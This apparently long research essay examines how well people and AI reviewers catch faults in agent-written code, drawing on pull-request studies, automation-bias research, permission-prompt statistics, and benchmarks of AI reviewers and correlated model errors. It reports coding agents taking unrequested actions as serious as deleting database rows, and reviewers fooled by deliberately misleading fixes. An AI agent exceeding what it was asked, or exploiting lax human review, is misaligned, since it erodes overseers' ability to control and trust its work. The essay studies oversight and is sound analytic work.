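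None of these three experiments measured whether people find more defects when they know that an AI wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) also notes that there is limited evidence on how approval decisions differ between code written by humans and code written by AI. Labelling AI-written code seems likely to make reviews take somewhat longer, and it has not yet been shown to help reviewers catch more defects.

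### What people object to after the tests have passed

The practical value of human review is in catching faults that automated tests miss. METR has studied such faults twice, using fixes that AI agents wrote for real problems in open-source projects.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) judged 296 pull requests by five AI models. The pull requests addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues graded by automated tests. The maintainers weren't told which pull requests came from models, though they could sometimes have guessed. They would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

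METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. The 32% of human fixes that the maintainers rejected is as close as any figure here to a false alarm rate for expert reviewers. It probably overstates that rate, because standards may have risen since the original merges and the maintainers couldn't run the usual automated checks. They also thought the human fixes were, on average, about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections must have been over small changes.

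Some of the agents' fixes needed more than minor cleanup. The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting fixes that had passed the tests: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to solve the original problem. Tests can miss the last two because they check only the cases that someone thought to include. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks about 50 minutes long, judging by the tests, but only about eight minutes long, judging by the maintainers' decisions.

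METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, describes these problems in detail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours on average, and its work passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff, who weren't maintainers of the projects, read 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but one of those four got the core of the task wrong, none had adequate tests of its own, and three had poor or missing documentation. The staff estimated that the passing submissions would need another 26 minutes of human work on average.

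Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and the agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments. METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of the complaints about quality. The proportion of rejected fixes has probably fallen since then, but people can still find faults that tests miss, because tests check only the behavior they were written to check. METR used the reviewers' verdicts as the standard of correctness, so the number of faults they missed is unknown.

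### Which faults people find

Reviewers are best at catching faults that are visible in the lines they are reading, such as confusing names, duplicated blocks and out-of-date comments. Such problems make up about 77% of what reviewers report, according to research cited in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. Part of the reason may be that they are more common than bugs.

People can also recognise code that does the wrong thing if they know what it was supposed to do. METR's maintainers knew their projects and could read the original issue. When Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud, the programmers did well on functions where they could compare the written description with the code one condition at a time. One participant who read the description of the function about three numbers saw immediately that the assertion never checked whether the numbers were whole. When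 participants relied on intuition, they were wrong in seven of 12 cases.

This helps to explain why reviewers often overlook missing code. A check that nobody wrote doesn't appear in the diff. The flaws in Braz and colleagues' experiment and in the profile-editing code were both missing checks. A written list of requirements gives the reviewer something to compare the code with, and when an agent writes the code, the prompt is often a rough version of that list. In the eye-tracking experiment, each labelled passage came with the prompt that had supposedly produced it, and 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review, some of them as a requirement to check the code against. But a reviewer who relies on the prompt will probably overlook security if the person who wrote it did.

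Reviewers rarely discuss some dangerous faults. *Why Your Code Review Process Might Be Missing Its Biggest Security Risks* compared the weaknesses reviewers discussed with the known vulnerabilities of the same systems. Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for its data, came up less often in review than their share of the vulnerabilities would suggest. To spot one, a reviewer may have to work out how large a piece of data could be by the time it reaches a particular line, which can depend on code in another file.

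Concurrency faults should be even harder to see, because they appear only when two parts of a program run at the same time and their steps happen in an unlucky order. Each part can look correct by itself, and if that order occurs once in 10,000 runs, the tests will usually pass too. None of the experiments described here measured how often reviewers catch these faults.

All of these studies concern honest mistakes, and a flaw that its author has deliberately hidden would be harder to find.

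Problems that span files are a particular weakness with agent-written code. Huang (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found that agents often write new code for something the project can already do, and so create more duplication than human developers. To notice this, a reviewer must remember the older code, since the diff doesn't show it. The reviewers in Huang's data responded to agents' pull requests with more neutral or positive emotion than to those written by people. The duplicate usually works at first, but it causes trouble later when someone fixes a bug in one copy without knowing about the other.

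## How carefully do people check AI-written code under load?

The reviewers who caught about half of the faults in experiments had good reason to expect faults. A reviewer at work may have thirty changes waiting, nearly all of them fine. Psychologists studied this kind of work among pilots and industrial plant operators long before coding agents existed.

### Why attention fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a task partly because they think people are unreliable at it, and then ask a person to monitor the machine. She cited vigilance experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. She added that when a machine makes decisions faster than a person can, or using more information, the person can only judge whether those decisions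 look acceptable.

Reading a diff is less monotonous than watching a display, but rare faults still make careful reading feel pointless. Suppose one change in 50 has a serious fault. A careful reviewer spends 20 minutes on each change and finds half the faults, while a reviewer who skims spends two minutes and finds none. The careful reviewer then spends 30 extra hours for each fault found. If agents improve until only one change in 100 is faulty, that rises to 60 hours. Better agents therefore make careful reading less rewarding, even if they write so much code that the total number of faults goes up.

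Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, adds to the problem. People miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, a reviewer may approve a faulty change because its tests passed, or believe an agent's mistaken account of what caused a bug. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that people check a machine less when other tasks compete for their attention, that experts do so too, and that neither simple practice nor instructions prevent it.

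Most of that evidence comes from cockpits and control rooms. For code review, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* argues from a hypothetical example rather than measurements. In the example, an agent links a small interface change to the wrong issue, and the change's author approves the link without checking it. Other agents then use the link to summarise the change. The system picks reviewers with the wrong expertise and gives them a confidently worded summary that misdescribes what the change does.

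A clear description and tidy code also used to suggest that the author had thought about the problem, because they took effort to produce. A model can produce both even when its reasoning is unsound. Comments from an AI reviewer can also mislead people by influencing where they look. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-generated reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems, but no more of the serious ones, and saved them no time.

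### What the GitHub records contain

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). Of these, 61% had no recorded review, AI agents alone reviewed 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

Duma and colleagues compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects to test whether reviewers approve agents' code without checking it, even though they check other people's.

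| | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, shared projects | People's pull requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Only AI reviewers | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Some human participation | 16% | 30% | 31% |

In the shared projects, people took part in review almost equally often whether an agent or a person wrote the code. The other projects account for most of the 61%. About 74% of agents' pull requests there had no recorded review, and people took part in only 10%. Some of these projects may have only one active maintainer and nobody else to review the code. A project's habits seem to matter more than whether an agent wrote the code, though Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

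People commented differently on agents' pull requests than on other people's. About 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on people's. Excluding those instructions and other commands to automated systems, people wrote 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one. The remaining comments can be as short as "thanks" or "LGTM". A comment ordering a fix doesn't show whether the maintainer fully understood the fault or passed on an error message unread.

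A missing review record also doesn't mean that nobody read the code. Duma and colleagues count every merge without a recorded review as unreviewed, because they can't tell which of these merges were made carefully.

Duma and colleagues' count of 39,122 comments may also have missed some written reviews. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers the same dataset and the same number of pull requests, and lists exactly 39,122 general comments. It also lists 28,875 formal reviews, which reviewers file when they approve a change or ask for revisions, and 26,868 further review comments. Duma and colleagues seem to have left out both the formal reviews and the further review comments. Using all three sources, and removing bots and empty entries, Watanabe and colleagues found comments on 7,408 pull requests, or 22%. Some of the empty entries were probably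 silent approvals, so people looked at a larger share than this, though it is unknown how much larger.

The records are therefore good evidence that most of these changes have no written record of human judgement, so anyone investigating why a faulty one got through would have nothing to read. But we can't tell from the records how many changes people approved without looking at them.

### Quick merges and tidy descriptions

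Watanabe and colleagues studied whether how an agent describes its change affects people's responses. They compared five agents on the length and structure of their descriptions, their politeness and the size of their changes. Only OpenAI's Codex frequently used headings and lists.

| Agent | Share merged | Median time from opening to merging or closing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | About 1 minute |
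| Cursor | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 2 hours |
| Devin | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13 hours |

More structured descriptions were associated with faster responses and faster completion. A clear layout may help reviewers understand a change sooner, but Codex also made smaller changes, and Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that its changes may have been easier or better. Only one of the five agents wrote well-structured descriptions, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations. The choice of agent also explained less than 2% of the variation in how long people took to first comment, so any effect of the description on that delay must be small.

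The one-minute median is more informative than the headings, because a minute is too short to open an unfamiliar change, understand it and decide whether to merge it. Developers may have read Codex's code before opening the pull request, in which case GitHub has no record of that review, or they may have merged it on trust. Either way, they did not scrutinize most of these changes in the pull request itself.

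Polite descriptions don't seem to make reviewers respond more favorably. Cursor wrote notably polite descriptions and received the highest share of negative comments, yet people still merged about two thirds of its changes. Watanabe and colleagues note that negative comments often concern presentation, and they take the merges as a sign that code quality still matters.

### What reviewers say and what they do

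Reviewers say they are wary of AI-written code. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept various changes without further explanation if the automated checks had passed. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

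| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Concurrency | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The biggest drop was for refactoring, which is meant to reorganise code without changing its behaviour. Tests can't fully confirm that the behaviour is unchanged, so reviewers have to rely partly on the author's word, and they evidently trust an AI's word less. The gap is small for concurrency and security because reviewers already wanted an explanation from every author.

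Rahman and colleagues treat these gaps as upper limits because every participant rated people's changes before AI's, which can encourage a contrast, and because the question about AI put more emphasis on explanation from a human. Still, the answers fit participants' written comments. Of the 200 who described how their reviewing had changed, 125 mentioned checking more actively, for example by running the code themselves or looking closely at its tests. About 65% of all participants said that a vague, generic AI-written description made them more likely to postpone or skip a review. One participant complained of submitters "treating the reviewer as a human debugger".

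Some observed behaviour supports these claims. Reviews took longer at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, and Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code. Other behaviour counts against them. At the company He and colleagues followed, the median reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals as before, and on GitHub people wrote fewer direct comments on agents' changes than on people's.

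The findings conflict partly because of who answered the survey. One of its mailing lists contained only people who had posted at least one review comment, so it left out anyone who approves everything without commenting. The 11.8% figure likewise covers only conversations, so it excludes changes merged without comment. It seems likely that reviewers are more careful with the AI-written changes they discuss, while a growing number of other changes get little or no discussion. Reviewers can also intend to question every AI refactoring but still approve one at the end of the day because the tests pass.

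Wariness has also made some reviewers less willing to teach. Of the 195 participants who explained how their communication had changed, 54 described more direct, checklist-like reviews with less mentoring. Some had stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output. Skipping those comments makes sense if no one would learn from them, but beginners use AI too, and they may be getting less of the instruction that would help them judge code later.

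### Permission prompts

Permission prompts also test attention, and Anthropic's paid testers mostly failed that test. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users now approve 97% of prompts, up from 93% earlier in 2026. Refusals therefore fell from about 7% to 3%, although better models requesting fewer foolish actions could explain the drop as well as fatigue could.

The approval rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking at prompts. According to Anthropic, in June 2026 nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts disabled.

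Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, Claude had done something the user hadn't explicitly asked for that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% for flagged sessions where an automated check made the decisions. Users choose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. But the objection that the paid testers had nothing to lose doesn't apply here, because these were real projects.

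Experienced users let Claude run without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work by Claude, typically about 45 seconds long. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

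That is plausible, but many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. Users made only 32% of them to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because they had enough help or wanted to take over. If experienced users follow the same pattern, they correct Claude in about 3% of turns. Interrupting also works only if someone is watching and the mistake takes time, so a user can stop Claude five minutes into a bad design but can't stop a deletion that takes a second.

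People also supervised complex work less. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex ones. Some of this relaxation may be justified. Inside Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. People should check a more reliable agent less often, but we can't tell from the approval rate or the interruption rate whether they have relaxed by the right amount.

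### Approving code without understanding it

Many engineers say they approve code they only partly understand. Kerner reports that in the survey sponsored by the AI review vendor CodeRabbit, 82% of respondents said developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand. But 58% said they understand the intent and not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 18% said reviewers in general regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

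The reported figures don't cover how much of the detail engineers understood in code their colleagues wrote, and few reviewers have ever understood everything they approved. But the survey does make the 82% figure less reassuring, because "manual review" evidently includes a good deal of reading for the general idea.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment that directly measured the loss of understanding. The researchers gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks. Each participant solved one task alone, solved another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each solution, using a ready-made one for the third task, and asked the participants to find them.

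| | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with AI | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Marked lines that had no planted fault | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Memory explains much of the advantage. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own work, but for only 34% of those they found in code they had made with AI. The catch rates are high because the tasks were tiny and participants knew there were faults to find, so the differences between the columns matter more than the rates themselves.

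The AI saved about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute of searching later. But the code was a single method, and several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with larger programs. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Ten of the 33 people interviewed admitted they checked the AI's code only superficially, and one described the method as "tests pass, zap, done". Screen recordings showed no obvious sign that participants spent the saved time on extra testing.

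The middle column describes someone who worked with a chatbot on every step. An engineer who hands the whole task to an agent may be closer to the last column, which already describes the reviewer. If an author and a reviewer find faults at the rates in the table and miss them independently, about 4% of faults escape both people when the author wrote the code alone, about 7% when the author used a chatbot, and about 11% when neither person has seen the code before. Real reviewers tend to miss the same faults, so more would escape in every case. Still, a company could lose much of its protection even if its review process stayed the same.

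People also don't reliably notice what they have failed to understand. After the programming, 18 of the 33 participants rated themselves as understanding the AI-assisted code as well as their own. Higher ratings were associated with faster fault-finding, but a team that asks developers whether they understood what their agent wrote will still often get a more reassuring answer than it should.

### Does the skill fade?

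Bainbridge warned that people lose skills they don't use, and that the operators of the first automated plants were relying on what they had learned running the plants by hand. Later operators would not have that practice. If the same happens in software, today's reviewers can judge AI-written code because they spent years writing their own, and successors without that experience may not be able to.

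The best evidence for this is about learning skills rather than forgetting them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI help. The AI group understood the library less well and were worse at reading code and finding bugs, which are skills a reviewer needs. They averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* (2026). The AI group also wasn't significantly faster on average.

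How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, about as well as those without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Participants chose their own approach, so weaker programmers may have been more likely to have the AI write the code.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI help scored 89% on a coding task, and those without scored 69%. Immediately afterwards, only 48% of the students with AI help could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of those without. Coding agents may weaken students' memory of their code more than chatbots do. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54 students built websites. Those who used a coding agent could recall and explain much less of their own code than those who used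 a chatbot.

Other experiments didn't find that AI help reduced comprehension. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people answered four questions about code they had read, and averaged 3.22 correct answers with AI help and 3.23 without. They reacted 11% more slowly with AI in a test of mental workload, but didn't report working harder. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), people who added to an existing program scored 48% on comprehension with GitHub Copilot and 52% without, which was not a significant difference. Those who actively verified the code understood more.

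Most of this disagreement comes from what people used the AI for. Their understanding of existing code barely changed when the AI helped them work on it, but they remembered and learned less when it wrote the code or solved the exercises for them. Sample size matters too, because *Faster but Not Wiser* had only 15 participants and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

AI can also hide a lack of understanding. In *ChatGPT* (2026), a very small experiment on changing unfamiliar code, everyone who understood the code well finished the task and everyone who understood it badly failed, with or without AI. Among people who partly understood it, two of the three with AI finished, while everyone without AI failed. A manager who saw only the finished work would have rated those two as highly as the people who understood the code well.

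None of these experiments followed experienced reviewers for years, so they don't show whether reviewers forget how to judge code. Regular reviewing might be enough to maintain the skill. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, frequent reviewers were better at spotting the security flaw, but they had learned to program by writing code themselves. A company that stops giving beginners code to write probably won't notice any harm until its current reviewers leave, and training replacements would then take years.

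## Can AI reviewers catch what people miss?

When people have too little time to read every code change, a company can also have an AI review the changes. AI reviewers can catch much of what people miss. In a 2026 benchmark, the best one found 64% of the bugs that people had merged into open-source projects and noticed only later. It is less clear how carefully people read code after an AI has reviewed it, or how well a model finds faults in code that a similar model wrote.

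### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer is a model given the diff and asked to list any problems. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduced the company's review tool in March 2026, describes a team of agents instead. When someone opens a pull request, several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of fault. A verification step then checks each suspected fault against what the code does. On the team that builds Claude Code, several verifiers vote on each finding, according to Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026). The tool removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average. At launch, the tool could not approve changes.

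Suppose one agent suspects that a new export button will fail when a file name contains a slash. A verifier follows the name through the code, sees that an earlier function removes slashes, and drops the finding. Another agent notices that the button overwrites existing files without prompting the user. The verifier confirms this, and the finding goes to the top of the list.

Splitting the work lets the searching agents report weak suspicions. Suppose they report ten, of which three are real, and the verifiers keep 90% of the real ones and reject 80% of the others. About four comments then reach the engineer, and about two thirds of them are right. However, the verifiers sometimes reject a real bug.

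OpenAI trained a single model to review code and gave it the whole codebase and the ability to run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this access helped a GPT-5 reviewer catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. But review agents in the benchmark described in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* spent 75% of their turns reading and searching and only 8% running anything. Running code can settle questions that reading can't. On one task, Claude Opus 5 installed the development tools, built the program and proved that the finished package was missing a file the program needed.

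### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic tested its AI reviewer on the company's own past bugs. It estimates that if Claude had automatically reviewed every change, it would have stopped about one in three of the bugs that led to earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. These bugs had all got past the company's existing checks, so the figure estimates what AI review would have added to those checks. The reviewer might find most of the bugs that are easier to catch.

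A Claude reviewer might also do worse on new code. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the code behind those incidents, but Claude now writes most of the company's code, and a Claude reviewer may overlook the kinds of mistakes that a Claude author makes. The analysis also doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised along with the correct warnings, or whether a busy engineer would have acted on those warnings.

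Anthropic also reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the tool. This isn't a catch rate either, because nobody knows how many bugs those pull requests contained. Many of the new comments could be about bugs that the author's next test would have exposed anyway. The tool comments on 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and 31% of those under 50. Both a good reviewer and one that simply comments more on longer changes would produce this pattern.

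Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is encouraging, but they can also ignore comments they disagree with instead of marking them.

### Tests with known bugs

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* measures catch rates with CRBugBench, a set of 1,000 changes with known bugs from 98 open-source projects. In half of the changes, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the merge. In the other half, people found the bug afterwards, and the researchers traced it back to the change that introduced it. Each AI reviewer got the project as it stood at the time and wasn't told there was a bug. The table shows how often each reviewer's five most serious findings included the known bug.

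| Reviewer | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs people found after merging | Findings per review (after-merge bugs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.8 |

The third column shows how many of the bugs that people missed each model caught. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found about a third, a similar share to the reviewer in Anthropic's retrospective analysis. Five months later, Opus 5 found almost two thirds. Part of the improvement comes from Opus 5 writing more. Counting only the top finding in each review, the rate rose from 27.0% to 36.2%. Labs have released stronger models since, so today's rates are probably higher.

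The reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from two large private codebases at one company than on the open-source projects. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the diff itself, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and that difference explains about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have seen some of the open-source code and its later fixes during training, but they can't have seen the private code. An AI laboratory's codebase is also large and private, so the lower rates are a better guide to what it can expect.

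When agents missed a bug, they had usually looked in the right file. Across six leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%. Sometimes the author's explanation misled them. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the author described the intended behavior in both the change description and a code comment, and every model endorsed the code even though it did something else.

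That trust should make deliberate deception hard to catch. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI judge averaged only 55.4% accuracy when checking security fixes designed to mislead it. Random guessing would have scored 50% if half of the fixes were sound.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report much lower catch rates. They tested nine AI reviewers on 174 changes with known bugs, and the best found about a third of the bugs. Their strongest model was the older GPT-5.2, and four of their own eight systems made only one pass over the diff. They also traced each bug to the change that last touched the faulty lines, but that change may have been harmless when someone wrote it. The CRBugBench researchers used a model to remove such cases.

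Pereira and colleagues found that Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, caught only 8.1% of the known bugs, even though AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful. A company that surveyed its engineers about this tool would probably hear that the comments were good, and could easily conclude that the tool was protecting the codebase.

### The cost of false alarms

CRBugBench provides no false alarm rate. Opus 5 made about six findings per review, and each change had one known bug, so the other findings could be real bugs that nobody had noticed, matters of taste or mistakes. If an engineer needs five minutes to check each of these, checking them all adds nearly half an hour to every change.

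Mahmud (2026) measured false alarms directly, according to *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026). Twelve current models reviewed pairs of short programs in Verilog, a language for designing chips. One program in each pair was correct and the other had a bug, which Mahmud confirmed by simulation. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy programs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty and a reviewer catches 97 of them. With a false alarm rate of 2%, it would also reject 18 of the 900 good changes. With a rate of 59%, it would reject 531, and engineers would soon learn to ignore it.

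OpenAI accepts a lower catch rate to avoid this. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost, which they write as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20, a comment about a bug that would take two hours to fix later needs at least a 21% chance of being right to be worth making. For a bug that would take 15 minutes, the chance has to be at least 86%. A reviewer following this rule will leave out many possible small faults it detects, so a review with no comments doesn't mean it detected none.

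How often engineers act on comments is a rough test of whether the balance is right. At OpenAI, comments led to a code change 53% of the time on people's pull requests and 46% on those its Codex agent wrote alone. AI reviewers on public GitHub projects have done much worse. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from review agents.

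Chowdhury and colleagues also studied agent-written pull requests on GitHub that had received comments but no formal verdict. People merged 45.2% of the 281 that only review agents had commented on, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The researchers attribute much of the gap to noisy comments. In 59 of the 98 abandoned pull requests that only agents had reviewed, fewer than about a third of the comments mentioned a serious subject such as a crash, a security flaw or an architectural problem.

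The study doesn't adequately support that explanation. It identified serious comments largely by keywords, which can miss a plainly worded comment that a total is wrong. It also didn't calculate the share of serious comments on merged pull requests, which may have received equally noisy comments. It's at least as likely that maintainers didn't comment on changes they had no interest in merging. In any case, we can't infer the catch rate from the merge rate, because a reviewer that found more real bugs would also stop more merges.

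False alarms waste effort even when no person reads them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code the change hadn't touched.

### People and AI reviewing together

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether people and AI review code better together (McAleese, Pokorny et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). It paid contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it in review. It then used these descriptions to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. In one example, a function was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "safedir", but it checked only that the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT flagged the risk that an attacker could create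 another folder whose name began the same way.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the deliberately added bugs than contractors reviewing alone, though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python but sometimes didn't know the particular library involved, and McAleese and colleagues were sure that some people could have beaten the model. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some and more rarely added their own. Together they reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone and caught about as many real ones.

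In an experiment with 29 developers described in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, those who started from a ChatGPT review kept 89% of the problems it listed. They concentrated on the lines it had flagged and may have overlooked problems elsewhere. They saved no time, because they had to check the model's comments, and they did not find more of the serious problems. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar that compared AI reviews written in advance to an assistant that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred the reviews written in advance, which does not show that those reviews catch more errors, and their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

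These trials used models that are now old, and a better model would direct people's attention to better places. CRBugBench estimates that people and the best agent, Opus 5, would together catch 82.1% of bugs, compared with 71.9% for the agent alone. It calculated this figure without testing people and agents together. The benchmark was built so that people had caught half of the bugs before merging, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 points. The estimate assumes that reviewers would read as carefully after seeing an AI's findings as they would without them. If they only checked the AI's list, the pair would catch at most 71.9%.

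People would still contribute something different from AI agents if they kept reading the code. In the CRBugBench data, human reviewers were relatively better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, while agents were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems.

### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer helps only with bugs that the first one missed. If each reviewer misses a share m of the bugs, and r is the correlation between their misses, then the share that both miss is

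m² + r × m × (1 − m)

The table assumes that each reviewer misses 40%.

| Correlation between misses | Bugs that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 0.59 | 30% |
| 0.91 | 38% |
| 1 (identical) | 40% |

If the two reviewers' misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 24 of the 40 bugs in every hundred that the first misses. It catches 12 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and two if the correlation is 0.91.

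*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how closely models' errors matched when they estimated unfamiliar quantities. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. Thirty answers from one model carried about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. The models were small and weren't reviewing code, so these numbers only indicate how large the problem of shared errors could be in code review. They do show why a vote among copies of one model can remove random slips but not a misunderstanding that all the copies share.

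Larger models also make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes that on one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, random picks among them would match 33% of the time. Better models may therefore catch more bugs individually, but a second one may catch fewer of the bugs the first missed.

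CRBugBench has the most direct evidence about code. It tested several ways of having GPT-5.6 Sol review changes. When there was more than one review, a coordinating agent merged the findings. These figures average the two kinds of bug.

| Method | Bugs found in the top five findings | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 57% | $1.80 |
| One review, with a request to be comprehensive | 63% | $1.60 |
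| Three reviews by the same model, merged | 61% | $6.30 |
| Three reviews by different models, merged | 60% | $6.20 |
| Five reviews by the same model, merged | 62% | $9.80 |

Three independent reviews that each caught 57% of the bugs would catch 92% together, but the actual reviews caught 61%. The coordinating agent may have discarded some correct findings, and the limit of five hides others, but a gap of 31 points suggests that the reviews mostly found and missed the same bugs. Using three different models didn't help. Asking one model to look harder worked slightly better than any of the teams and cost much less.

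### A different model or a fresh start

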